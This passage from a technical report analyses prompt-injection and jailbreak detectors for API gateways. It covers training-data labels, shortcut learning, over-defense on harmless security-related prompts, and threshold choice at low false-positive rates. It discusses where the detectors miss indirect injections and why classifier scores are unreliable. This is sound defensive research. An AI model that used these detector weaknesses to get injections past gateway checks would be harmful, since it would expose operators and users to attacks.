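Li and Liu combined 20 public datasets with their own synthetic prompts, and they give counts for every source. The combined data contain 61,089 harmless examples and 15,666 injections, so about 20% are attacks. HackAPrompt is the largest source of attacks, with 5,000, and a collection of chatbot instructions is the largest source of harmless text, with 16,000. Only 111 of the attacks come from InjecAgent, so the classifier was trained on few attacks in the form of tool results.

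### When the same prompt gets different labels

Datasets differ in what counts as an attack, and role-play is a clear example. Li and Liu's harmless examples include 170 from Awesome ChatGPT Prompts, a collection of prompts that mostly ask the model to act as someone or something. Fomin lists role-play among the attack types in Qualifire. The rule-based risk score in Akinrele and Gowda's *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) adds points for phrases such as "act as".

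Suppose a prompt asks a model to play a burglar in a film and explain how to get into a neighbour's flat. Three published definitions give different labels:

| Definition | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fomin's "malicious" class | malicious | it seeks harmful help through role-play |
| Prompt Guard 2 | benign | it doesn't try to override earlier instructions |
| The injection class of the first Prompt Guard | depends on the source | it is an injection if it appears in a web page, but not if the user typed it |

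None of the labels is wrong, although a classifier that receives only the text can't apply the third definition.

Such differences can largely determine a test result. For example, a detector that flags 54 of 60 injections and none of 40 plain requests for harmful help has a recall of 90% if only the injections count as attacks, and 54% if all 100 prompts do.

If identical prompts appeared equally often with opposite labels, cross-entropy loss would push their score towards 0.5. In practice, prompts from two collections differ slightly in length, punctuation or layout, so a network can lower its loss by learning to predict the label from those differences.

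### Learning the source instead of the attack

In what researchers call shortcut learning, a model relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training data but has no necessary connection to the task. If every Enron email is labeled harmless and every Mosscap prompt is labeled an attack, a classifier can get both right by distinguishing emails from password-game prompts.

Fomin put the same system prompt before every Mosscap and Gandalf entry in his benchmark. The prompt tells the model that it holds a secret password and must never reveal it. A classifier could label all 10,114 entries correctly from that prompt alone, ignoring what the player typed.

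A classifier trained on Li and Liu's data could also learn to use a prompt's source dataset as a shortcut for deciding whether it is an attack. About two-thirds of the harmless examples come from datasets that contribute no attacks, and about 41% of the attacks come from datasets that contribute no harmless text. Testing on new prompts from the same datasets won't reveal the problem because the shortcut still works on them.

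### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, measured how much an ordinary test can overstate a classifier's performance. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After he merged the Gandalf dataset into Mosscap, six of the 17 remaining datasets contained only attacks, five contained only harmless text and six contained both.

He trained a linear probe on a language model's activations for each prompt, rather than training a small encoder classifier. With Llama 3.1 8B, the main model in his study, the probe used the 4,096 numbers that the last layer produced for the final token of the user's message. His results are therefore indirect evidence about DeBERTa detectors, although developers train those on many of the same collections.

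Fomin's ordinary test was five-fold cross-validation. He divided the prompts into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating until each part had served as the test. Prompts from every dataset appeared in both the training and test sets. In the stricter test, which he calls leave-one-dataset-out, he trained on all the datasets except one and tested on that one.

The probe's ROC-AUC fell from 0.996 in the ordinary test to 0.912 in the stricter one, which means the share of attack-and-harmless pairs it ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.4% to 8.8%. Probes on three other language models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points of ROC-AUC.

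Six datasets came with official test prompts, which allow a comparison by source:

| Dataset | Accuracy with the source in training | Accuracy with the source held out |
|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard (mixed attacks and harmless prompts) | 97.9% | 96.7% |

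The probe flagged 17.4% of Enron's ordinary company emails when it hadn't trained on that dataset. It flagged only 0.4% of Dolly's instructions when it hadn't trained on Dolly, probably because the remaining data contained many similar instructions.

Some of the drop has causes other than shortcuts. Leaving out Mosscap removes nearly all the password attacks, so the probe is tested on an unfamiliar kind of attack as well as an unfamiliar source. The overall ROC-AUC also pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, whose scales may not match. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 for jayavibhav. But pooling can't explain the poor ranking within individual datasets, where ROC-AUC fell as low as 0.655 for BIPIA.

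Accuracy also varied widely between datasets of the same type and between models. When each dataset was held out of training in turn, the Llama probe detected 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 42.8% of those in HarmBench. It detected 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, while a probe on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B detected none. An operator can't predict from the type of attack alone how well a classifier will detect attacks from a new source.

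### How many features were shortcuts

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally represents one concept. He trained a classifier on these features and examined the 50 with the largest weights. For each one, he calculated

retention = the lowest value of (weight without one dataset / weight with all datasets)

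Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full classifier. If leaving out one dataset lowers the weight to 1.8, the feature's retention is 0.9. If leaving out another lowers it to 0.06, retention is 0.03, which suggests that the weight came almost entirely from that dataset.

Fomin counted features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. In Llama 3.1 8B, 14 of the top 50 features (28%) were shortcuts, as were 44% in Gemma 3 27B. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

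Eight of the 14 features did little to separate attacks from harmless prompts overall. The other six separated the two classes well but lost much of their weight when one dataset was missing. A developer who checked only how often a feature appears in each class would miss those six.

A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the features 96.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% by chance. Source cues were therefore easy to find, but the attack classifier didn't necessarily depend on them. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcut features, average ROC-AUC on the mixed datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features carried much the same information. He therefore doesn't claim that these shortcuts caused the drop.

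He also tried seven known methods for making classifiers work across sources, such as giving small datasets more weight and training the classifier to ignore a prompt's origin. Their effects on accuracy ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. The worst result came from deleting the parts of the activations that best identified the dataset, which raised detection by 21.4 points on LLMail-Inject but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent. This suggests that some of the deleted information also helped to identify attacks.

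### How released detectors did on the same data

Fomin tested three released detectors without retraining them. The table shows the share of each type of prompt that they flagged.

| Detector | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Indirect injections | Password attacks | Harmless text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 99.8% | 96.6% | over 99.9% | 100% | 82.4% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.0% | 73.6% | 8.0% | 100% | 4.2% |
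| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100% | 0.4% |

The deepset detector's high recall means little because it also flagged most of the harmless text. Protect AI built its detector to find injections, so its score of zero on harmful requests mainly reflects a difference in definition. Its 8.0% on indirect injections is a real weakness, because the detector is meant to catch those attacks.

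All three detectors flagged every password attack, which is suspicious because players typed the attempts freely. Each input included Fomin's system prompt about the secret password, and Protect AI warns that its detector produces false alarms on system prompts. The detectors may have been reacting to the system prompt. Scoring that prompt followed by an innocent question would show whether they were.

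Fomin measured a false-positive rate of 0.4% for Prompt Guard 2, whereas Addagada found that it flagged nearly all harmless chatbot messages. They used different prompts, but the gap is so large that an error in Addagada's setup is a more likely explanation. At a 0.4% false-positive rate, Fomin's own probe detected only about 20% of jailbreaks and indirect injections. That comparison may favour Prompt Guard 2, because Fomin kept each test dataset out of his probe's training, and nobody outside Meta can check whether Meta did the same.

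### A ranking that changes with the test

Akinrele and Gowda reached a similar conclusion in May 2026 with small classifiers like those gateways use. They fine-tuned the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa on 694 prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench (a set of harmful and harmless requests) and deepset. They also trained a much simpler classifier that uses only word and word-pair frequencies. They repeated the training on three samples of the data and tested every version on prompts from familiar and unfamiliar sources.

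LLM Guard's injection scanner, running Protect AI v2 without retraining, served as an outside comparison. The table gives average recall at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Detector | Familiar sources | HarmBench and Alpaca | r1char9 and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 62.5% | 27.8% | 54.5% | 15.5% |
| Word frequencies with attack-phrase flags | 63.7% | 27.2% | 4.7% | 8.5% |
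| RoBERTa | 95.7% | 58.3% | 34.8% | 30.8% |
| DeBERTa | 94.5% | 52.2% | 60.0% | 29.3% |
| LLM Guard with Protect AI v2 | 27.4% | 20.6% | 0.3% | 33.3% |

LLM Guard did best of the five on Qualifire, whose prompts are conventional injections and jailbreaks, but even there it missed two-thirds of the attacks. Its scores in the first two columns are low partly because most prompts labeled as attacks in those tests are harmful requests, which Protect AI doesn't try to detect.

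The third test can't be dismissed in the same way. It combines 339 injections from the r1char9 dataset with 339 prompts from NotInject, Li and Liu's collection of harmless sentences containing words typical of attacks. At a 5% false-positive rate, LLM Guard caught only one of the injections, because it had scored some of the harmless sentences higher than almost all the attacks.

The flags in the second row are hand-written features that mark phrases such as requests to disregard rules. They slightly improved recall on familiar sources, so a developer who looked only at those sources would have kept them, but they cut recall from 54.5% to 4.7% on the NotInject test.

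Akinrele and Gowda also combined RoBERTa with their rule-based score. The score rises most for prompts written to replace earlier instructions or imitate a system message, and falls for prompts that appear to discuss attacks for research or teaching. At a 1% false-positive rate, the version with a separate score for each type of rule raised recall from 11.1% to 27.9% on the NotInject test, but only from 10.0% to 11.8% on Qualifire.

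These results come from very small training sets, and DeBERTa's recall in the third test had a standard deviation of 36.9 points across the three training samples. The researchers also set the threshold for each 5% figure using the test data itself, whereas an operator has to choose one before seeing the traffic. Still, the results show that a detector's rank on one dataset is poor evidence of its rank on another.

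### How PIGuard reduces trigger-word bias

Li and Liu tried to remove one kind of shortcut, in which a single word such as "ignore" raises the attack score. They call their method Mitigating Over-defense for Free because it needs no existing collection of false alarms.

Li and Liu first trained a classifier in the usual way, then gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token the classifier flagged revealed a bias. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and a language model checked the results. Li and Liu describe generating 1,000 sentences but list 762 in their training data, possibly because the check removed the rest. They added the sentences to the training data and trained a new classifier from scratch.

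Wrongly flagging a token as biased does little harm. If "book" ended up on the list, the classifier would be trained on another harmless sentence about books.

The table shows accuracy for different versions of the training. The format examples are the 435 injections in emails, CSV files and other formats, and the bias sentences are the harmless ones that contain flagged tokens.

| Training data | NotInject | Other harmless text | Attacks | Average |
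|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic data | 75.2% | 78.5% | 70.2% | 74.6% |
| With format examples | 64.3% | 81.4% | 76.0% | 73.9% |
| With bias sentences | 89.4% | 84.7% | 71.6% | 81.9% |
| With both, by continued training | 68.1% | 82.1% | 74.8% | 75.0% |
| With both, retrained from the beginning | 87.3% | 85.7% | 77.4% | 83.5% |

Although the 435 format examples were under 3% of the attacks, they improved detection but made the trigger-word problem worse. Adding the bias sentences more than reversed the damage, but only when Li and Liu retrained the classifier from scratch. Continuing to train the existing classifier left most of the bias in place.

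An existing technique for reducing shortcuts in language classifiers raised accuracy on NotInject almost as much as the method did, to 86.7%, but lowered detection of attacks from 76.0% to 65.5%.

Using more bias sentences improved accuracy on NotInject but lowered attack detection. With 500, the classifier detected 80.6% of attacks and got 74.6% of NotInject right. With 2,000, it detected 71.1% of attacks and got 92.6% of NotInject right. Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it had the best average, but they compared the options on the test data, and the average for 2,000 was only 0.2 points lower. An operator might reasonably prefer either 1,000 or 2,000.

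NotInject is also an unusually favourable test for this method. GPT-4o-mini wrote both NotInject and the bias sentences, using the same prompt and the same pattern of one, two or three trigger words, so the classifier could learn the style of those sentences as well as the harmless use of the words. On deliberately difficult harmless prompts from Lakera's PINT benchmark, accuracy rose by only 3.3 points, from 87.9% to 91.2%. Shire and Kim likewise found that training on difficult harmless prompts nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts but helped much less on prompts from outside sources.

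The attack results are similarly limited because Li and Liu trained on BIPIA's training data and then tested on BIPIA, so part of the 77.4% comes from a source the model had already seen in training. *PIGuard* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the paper, reports a 30.4% improvement over the best existing model, compared with 30.8% in the earlier version. The 30.8% is a relative increase in average accuracy, from 63.8% to 83.5%, or about 20 percentage points.

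### Duplicates, languages and age

Public datasets include text from each other and from the same websites, so two datasets with different names can contain the same text. Fomin found that 10.5% of his prompts had exact duplicates in another dataset. All of these were harmless, mostly common instructions and email headers. His stricter test holds out one dataset, but copies of its text can remain in the others, so deleting the duplicates would probably have made the test harder. His check for duplicates doesn't cover the private data used to train commercial detectors.

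Akinrele and Gowda removed overlaps between their training and test data before training. A developer who combines public datasets should also remove overlapping prompts before splitting off a test set. Otherwise, some of the test prompts may also be in the training data.

Most of the data is in English. The deepset dataset also includes German, and one of Fomin's collections contains 1,034 jailbreaks in several languages. His Llama probe detected only 55.8% of them when he left that collection out of training, but the prompts also came from an unfamiliar source, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of language. Shire and Kim's benchmark covers only English. Meta tested Prompt Guard 2 on machine translations, which can lack the slang, spelling mistakes and mixed languages of real users. Published recall is a weak guide for gateways that serve speakers of other languages, unless the developer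 tested on prompts that people wrote in those languages.

The data is also getting old. At least half of the attacks in Li and Liu's mixture come from collections dated 2023, when most people used language models as chatbots. Many players in those games attacked models that developers have since replaced. Attackers now have different goals because agents can read files and call tools, and the messages these agents process look different from a chat prompt.

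To retrain a classifier on newer text, an operator can collect recent harmless prompts and confirmed attacks from their own gateway, label them all by one written definition, and keep the newest for testing. Splitting by date and source gives a better estimate of how the classifier will handle next month's traffic than splitting at random.

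## Thresholds and false alarms

Suppose a gateway receives a million requests, of which 0.1% are attacks. A classifier with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 attacks, but it also flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only about 8% of its 10,890 alarms are real. If the operator could lower the false-positive rate to 0.1% without losing recall, false alarms would fall to 999 and about 47% of all alarms would be real.

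The general rule is

real alarms / false alarms = (attacks / harmless requests) × (recall / false-positive rate)

In the example, there are 999 harmless requests for every attack, and recall is 90 times the false-positive rate, so there are about 11 false alarms for every real one. Perfect recall would improve that ratio by only 11%, while cutting the false-positive rate to a tenth would improve it tenfold. For at least half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate can be no higher than about 0.09%.

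A 1% false-positive rate also affects many users, because each sends many prompts. Someone who sends 50 harmless prompts a day has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm that day at a 1% rate, and about a 5% chance at 0.1%. These figures assume that false alarms occur at random, but in practice they fall mostly on people who write about certain subjects.

### Recall at very low false-positive rates

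In *PromptShield*, Jacob and colleagues measured recall at false-positive rates from 1% down to 0.05%. They chose this range because they doubted that any model provider would deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use.

Their test covers only indirect injection. They count all ordinary chatbot messages as harmless, because they consider users unlikely to attack themselves, and they place attacks only in data that an application passes to a model. They trained their own detectors on 20,000 prompts and tested every detector on about 24,000 prompts from other datasets. Some attacks in the training and test sets use the same four techniques with different wording, which gives their own detectors an advantage.

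| Detector | ROC-AUC | Recall at 1% false positives | at 0.5% | at 0.1% | at 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI v2 | 0.705 | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | 0.765 | 20.4% | 16.3% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 0.874 | 12.8% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 1.5% |
| PromptShield on DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.976 | 43.2% | 40.5% | 31.5% | 0.0% |
| PromptShield on Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 94.8% | 87.8% | 65.3% | 47.5% |

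Prompt Guard 1 has a higher ROC-AUC than PIGuard but catches fewer attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. The zeros for DeBERTa and Protect AI at 0.05% mean that no threshold below 1.0 brought their false-positive rate that low.

On the million requests described above, the Llama detector would raise 948 real alarms and 9,990 false ones at the 1% setting. At 0.1%, it would raise 653 real alarms and 999 false ones, so about 40% of the alarms would be real. The lower setting would give the operator a manageable number of alarms but miss another 295 attacks.

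Prompt Guard 1 needed a threshold of 0.99988 to bring its false-positive rate down to 1%. At the default threshold of 0.5, it caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged 2.9% of harmless prompts, and at 0.999 it still flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught 12.8% of attacks, while Meta had reported 71% at the same rate in its own tests.

Larger models generally did better at low false-positive rates, although size wasn't the only factor. FLAN-T5-base, a Google model with 223 million parameters, had 70.7% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 43.2% for DeBERTa-v3-base and 55.6% for the larger FLAN-T5-large. More training data raised the Llama model's recall at the 1% rate from 62.0% with 1,000 examples to 94.8% with 20,000, but at a 0.05% rate, the model trained on 5,000 examples did slightly better than the one trained on 20,000.

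The figures at a 0.05% false-alarm rate are rough because, even if all 24,000 test prompts were harmless, that rate would amount to only 12 false alarms. Jacob and colleagues also chose each threshold on the test data. They acknowledge that they should have used separate data, as an operator would have to.

### Over-defense and NotInject

Over-defense is the systematic flagging of harmless text because it resembles an attack in wording or form. Li and Liu built the NotInject test to measure over-defense caused by words that are common in attacks. They picked out words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in a collection of harmless prompts. GPT-4o-mini and three human reviewers removed irrelevant words, which left 113. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, split equally among those with one, two and three trigger words, and the researchers checked the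 prompts by hand.

The table converts Li and Liu's accuracy scores into the share of prompts that each detector flagged.

| Detector | NotInject | Other harmless text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99.1% | 73.2% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 65.9% | 91.5% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 13.8% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 9.2% | 79.1% |
| PIGuard | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 9.1% | 53.2% |
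| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 28.3% |

Li and Liu describe Protect AI's NotInject score as close to random guessing, but NotInject contains no attacks, so a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3 gets a nearly perfect score but misses most attacks, so the NotInject results are informative only alongside the other two columns.

Protect AI's detector shows over-defense most clearly, because it flagged NotInject prompts three times as often as other harmless text. deepset's detector flagged most harmless text of either kind, so trigger words account for only some of its false alarms. PIGuard, which Li and Liu trained on extra harmless sentences to reduce trigger-word bias, flagged NotInject prompts no more often than other harmless text. It still flagged about one in seven of the other harmless texts, which is too many for most gateways.

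Prompt Guard 1's result probably depends on which outputs count as an attack. Jacob and colleagues found that its injection class flagged even "hello!", so they used only its jailbreak class and measured a false-positive rate of 2.9%. Counting both classes as attacks would produce results like Li and Liu's.

More trigger words can cause more false alarms, even in models that look for harmful content in general. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that IBM's Granite safety model flagged 1.8% of NotInject prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Llama Guard 3's rate rose only from 0% to 0.9%, or one prompt in 113.

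Length can also cause false alarms. *PIShield* (2025) found extremely high false-positive rates on long harmless texts for DataSentinel, AttentionTracker and TaskTracker, three detectors built on language models. NotInject can't reveal this problem because its prompts are short. Li and Liu also say their test may underestimate over-defense in specialised fields such as healthcare and finance.

### Harmless prompts about security

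Shire and Kim tested over-defense on prompts people had actually written and on prompts made for the purpose. Their benchmark, PIDS-Bench, has a main collection of 35,000 attacks and harmless prompts, and several smaller sets for particular weaknesses. They trained three classifiers on the main collection, five times each with different random seeds: DeBERTa-v3-base, the smaller encoder DistilBERT, and a simple model based on word frequencies.

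The over-defense set has 1,472 harmless prompts. Shire and Kim took 872 from three public collections, including 664 from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They selected prompts about security, system prompts, instructions and similar subjects. They wrote the other 600 to resemble attacks, with subjects such as security training, policy discussions and role-play. Two annotators checked a sample of 200 prompts and agreed on whether 199 of them were harmless, so labelling errors can't explain high false-positive rates.

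The table gives false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.5. The ordinary prompts are those in the main test. For the three released detectors, the false-positive rates on these prompts are derived from the published F1 and recall.

| Classifier | F1, main test | Ordinary prompts | Security-related, public collections | Written to resemble attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.966 | 5.1% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
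| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 2.5% | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 1.2% | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| Protect AI v2 | 0.904 | about 4.6% | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.539 | under 0.2% | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3-1B | 0.569 | about 6% | 23.7% | 9.7% |

The DeBERTa classifier had the best F1 in the main test but flagged almost a third of the harmless security-related prompts from public collections. Protect AI v2 flagged far fewer of these prompts, though its recall in the main test was 85.8%. Prompt Guard 2 caught only 36.9% of the attacks.

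Shire and Kim found that their own classifiers raised more false alarms than the two general safety models, and suggest that training specifically on injections causes over-defense. However, they count Prompt Guard 2 as a general safety model, although Meta built it to detect attempts to override instructions. Protect AI's detector also doesn't fit the explanation well, since it specialises in injections but had the lowest false-alarm rate on the public prompts.

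The DeBERTa classifier flagged 59.1% of the public prompts that assigned the model a persona, set up a fictional scene or told it to run something, and 24.7% of the rest. In the word-frequency model, words such as "disregard", "guidelines" and "hidden" raised the attack score. That model gave a score of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists attacks. Shire and Kim suspect that DeBERTa relies on similar cues, but they didn't examine its internal workings.

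Reformatting the text made the DeBERTa classifier flag more prompts. Shire and Kim took 333 prompts from the over-defense set and presented each in three ways. The classifier flagged 71.9% of the prompts when they were wrapped in JSON (a format common in tool results), 79.6% when they were surrounded by other text, and 91.8% when they followed an authoritative instruction. That instruction could make some prompts look like real attacks to a human reader too. Shire and Kim checked that the changes preserved the prompts' meaning, but no independent annotators confirmed this.

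### Why moving the threshold didn't solve it

Shire and Kim tried thresholds from 0 to 1 on their three classifiers, looking for one that gave an F1 of at least 0.95 in the main test and a false-positive rate of at most 10% on the security-related prompts from public collections. No threshold met both requirements for any classifier with any seed. Among thresholds that met the F1 requirement, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the word-frequency model.

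Moving the threshold between middle values changes few verdicts because the classifiers were confidently wrong. In one DeBERTa run, 62.8% of the prompts in the over-defense set scored 0.1 or less and 32.1% scored 0.9 or more, so only about 5% fell in between.

The sweep may have missed useful thresholds near 1. Shire and Kim tuned their thresholds in steps of 0.002. If the sweep used the same steps, its highest threshold below 1 was 0.998, while Prompt Guard 1 needed 0.99988 in Jacob and colleagues' test. A threshold closer to 1 might have separated more of the false alarms from the attacks.

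An operator can also accept a lower F1. When Shire and Kim dropped their F1 requirement, DistilBERT could reach a 5% false-positive rate on the whole over-defense set, but its recall in the main test fell to 78.9%.

They also recorded the threshold that gave the best F1 on separate validation data. For DeBERTa, it was 0.01, 0.108, 0.152, 0.444 or 0.904, depending on the seed. Few prompts scored in the middle, so these differences had little effect on F1, and chance differences in a handful of prompts could decide which threshold came out best. But a threshold copied from one training run has no particular meaning for the next, even when the architecture and training data are identical.

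### Results by domain

Shire and Kim also tested the classifiers on medical, legal, financial and programming text. Each domain had 250 harmless texts from a public dataset and 250 attacks that GPT-4o-mini wrote in the domain's vocabulary. They give separate results for two classifiers.

| Domain | DistilBERT, false positives | DistilBERT, recall | Word frequencies, false positives | Word frequencies, recall |
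|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 0.2% | 99.9% | 0.0% | 98.8% |
| Legal | 25.4% | 99.2% | 25.2% | 96.8% |
| Financial | 1.0% | 100% | 1.2% | 99.6% |
| Programming | 2.9% | 43.5% | 0.4% | 91.6% |

DistilBERT would block a quarter of a law firm's harmless documents and let through more than half of the attacks on a coding assistant. An operator who looked only at average F1 would miss these opposite failures.

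The legal result is especially worrying because the harmless texts came from European Court of Human Rights cases, which Shire and Kim hadn't chosen for their resemblance to attacks. But the result is imprecise, because DistilBERT's false-positive rate on legal text had a standard deviation of 19.8 percentage points across the five seeds. One court's documents also may not represent legal text in general.

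### Training on difficult harmless prompts

Developers can try to reduce over-defense by training the classifier on hard negatives, which are harmless examples it is likely to mistake for attacks. Shire and Kim wrote 419 of them, added them to the training data and retrained both neural classifiers.

| False-positive rate | DeBERTa before | DeBERTa after | DistilBERT before | DistilBERT after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
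| Prompts written to resemble attacks | 48.1% | 0.1% | 48.4% | 1.2% |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | 31.4% | 31.0% | 46.1% | 39.0% |

Training almost eliminated false alarms on the prompts written for the benchmark. On the public prompts, it had no measurable effect on DeBERTa's false alarms, and DistilBERT's improvement wasn't statistically reliable across the five seeds. F1 in the main test stayed the same, but average F1 on the four specialised domains fell by 1.3 points for DeBERTa and 2.7 for DistilBERT.

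Adding more examples of the same kind is unlikely to help. Shire and Kim tried 100, 200, 300 and 419 hard negatives and found no clear trend in the false-positive rate on public prompts. The classifiers probably learned the style of the added examples, much as a classifier can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. Shire and Kim didn't test hard negatives from the same kind of source as the public prompts. An operator could do the equivalent by using false alarms from the gateway's own logs, which seem more promising.

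### What the rates mean for ordinary traffic

A gateway with Shire and Kim's DeBERTa classifier wouldn't flag 31% of all harmless requests, because they chose those prompts for their subject matter. The overall rate depends on how much of the traffic is similar. If s is the share of harmless requests that resemble the security-related prompts, then

overall false-positive rate = s × 31.4% + (1 − s) × 1.2%

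The overall false-alarm rate is about 1.5% at a company where 1% of harmless requests are of this kind, and about 7.2% at a security firm where 20% are. Both estimates may be too low, because the 1.2% comes from prompts similar to the training data.

Attacks are also much rarer in live traffic than in the benchmark. Shire and Kim calculate that with one attack per 999 harmless prompts, only 7.0% of the DeBERTa classifier's alarms and 3.8% of DistilBERT's would be real, even without an unusual share of security-related prompts.

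### The conflict over Prompt Guard 2

Published false-positive rates for Prompt Guard 2 86M range from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

| Harmless text | Share flagged | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | under 0.2% | Shire and Kim |
| Harmless text from several datasets | 0.4% | Fomin |
| Security-related prompts from public collections | 10.2% | Shire and Kim |
| Prompts written to resemble attacks | 22.3% | Shire and Kim |
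| Harmless requests to agents | 96% | Addagada |
| Harmless chatbot messages in ToxicChat | 98% | Addagada |

Some of the disagreement about recall comes from different labels. Shire and Kim count injections as attacks, while several of Addagada's test sets contain toxic messages or plain requests for harmful help, which Meta didn't design Prompt Guard 2 to catch. The difference in labels can't explain why a detector would flag almost every harmless message. Addagada's false-alarm rate for ordinary chatbot messages is also more than four times the rate for prompts written to look like attacks, even though ordinary messages should be easier to classify.

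Judging by Addagada's counts, Prompt Guard 2 seems to have flagged almost everything in his test. One of his test sets, BeaverTails, has 702 harmful examples and 532 harmless ones. Labelling every example harmful would be right 702 times, and he reports that Prompt Guard 2 was right 704 times. On ToxicChat, where most messages are harmless, it was right on 408 of 4,793.

A threshold mistakenly set close to 0 would produce this pattern, and running the first Prompt Guard by accident and counting its injection class might too. Reversed labels explain it less well, because they would make the detector miss explicit attempts to override instructions, but Addagada reports recall close to 100% on injection tests. He gives no threshold or label mapping for Prompt Guard 2, whereas Shire and Kim used a threshold of 0.5.

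Addagada's comparison of his classifier with Meta's Prompt Guard 2 has other problems. He says it covers 16 test sets, but he lists four wins for his classifier, 14 for Prompt Guard 2 and two ties, which makes 20. He also counts WMDP, a set of biology and chemistry questions, as a win for Prompt Guard 2 because it flagged more of them, although he says elsewhere that those questions aren't harmful.

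The evidence favours the low false-positive rates, but the conflict will remain unresolved until someone reruns Addagada's test with the settings stated.

Shire and Kim's recall of 36.9% for Prompt Guard 2 should also be read with some caution, because they treated it as a detector that outputs only a verdict and tried no other threshold. It does output scores, and a lower threshold could catch more attacks. Their result is still consistent with Fomin's, in which the detector missed more than half of the jailbreaks and more than half of the indirect injections.

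### Choosing a threshold on the gateway's own traffic

To choose a threshold, the operator should begin with the number of false alarms that the application and its staff can handle. If a gateway receives 100,000 harmless requests daily and the security team can investigate 100 false alarms a day, the false-positive rate can be at most 0.1%.

To find the matching threshold, the operator can run the classifier on, say, 20,000 recent requests and read the few hundred with the highest scores. After removing the real attacks, the operator sets the threshold so that it flags 20 of the harmless requests. Without the manual check, the threshold could end up too high. If 0.1% of requests are attacks, the sample contains about 20, and they could take up most of the highest scores.

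The operator then needs to check the threshold on requests from a later period. If the classifier flags none of 3,000 new harmless requests, the operator can be about 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.1%. A few hundred requests are not enough to confirm a rate that low.

A published threshold, such as the 0.9 that AgentGuard recommends for its PIGuard export, is a reasonable starting point for this process. The operator should repeat it after every retraining because the best threshold can change considerably.

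### Log-only mode

APISIX's alert setting and Gravitee's default of logging let an operator run the classifier on live requests without blocking any. The operator can then see which applications and subjects cause false alarms before turning on blocking. The gateway should record the score as well as the verdict so that the operator can later compare thresholds on the same requests.

The operator can't calculate recall from the logs, because nobody knows how many attacks scored below the threshold. To measure it, the operator has to send known attacks through the gateway, ideally hidden in the kinds of text that the applications process. Log-only mode also leaves the applications unprotected by the classifier, so a trial should have an end date.

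### Separate thresholds for each route

A gateway usually serves several applications, and the same threshold can produce very different false-positive rates across them. Jacob and colleagues trained a version of their Llama detector without chatbot conversations and set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.05% on application data. At that threshold, it flagged 0.32% of chatbot messages. Adding conversations to the training data lowered this rate to 0.06%, but recall on application data fell from 70.9% to 53.7%.

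The consequences of a mistake also differ between routes. With the Llama detector and the million requests from the start of this section, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% catches 295 more attacks but causes 8,991 more false alarms, or about 30 for each extra attack caught. That may be worthwhile for an agent that can send payments, but probably not for a tool that summarises public news.

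The gateway should choose the threshold from something the sender can't easily change, such as the application's credential. Shire and Kim point out that if the threshold depends on the form of the text, an attacker may be able to get a more lenient threshold by changing the form. They haven't tested separate thresholds, so it's unclear how much these would help.

### Sending uncertain scores to review

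Sending only the middle scores to a person or a language-model judge works if most of the classifier's mistakes fall there, but in the DeBERTa run described above, they didn't. A gateway that sent scores between 0.1 and 0.9 for review would have sent about 75 of the 1,472 harmless prompts to the reviewer and blocked about 473 others without review.

Reviewing every alarm would catch those mistakes but take much more work. With one attack per 999 harmless prompts, the same classifier would raise about 14 alarms for each attack it caught, or roughly 14,000 per million requests. A language-model judge could handle that number more easily than a security team. The operator should also review a random sample of the requests that passed, to find attacks that scored low.

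## Attacks inside documents and tool results

An agent may read dozens of emails, web pages and tool results to carry out one request, and any of them could contain an injection. These indirect injections are harder for text classifiers to detect than attacks that a user types.

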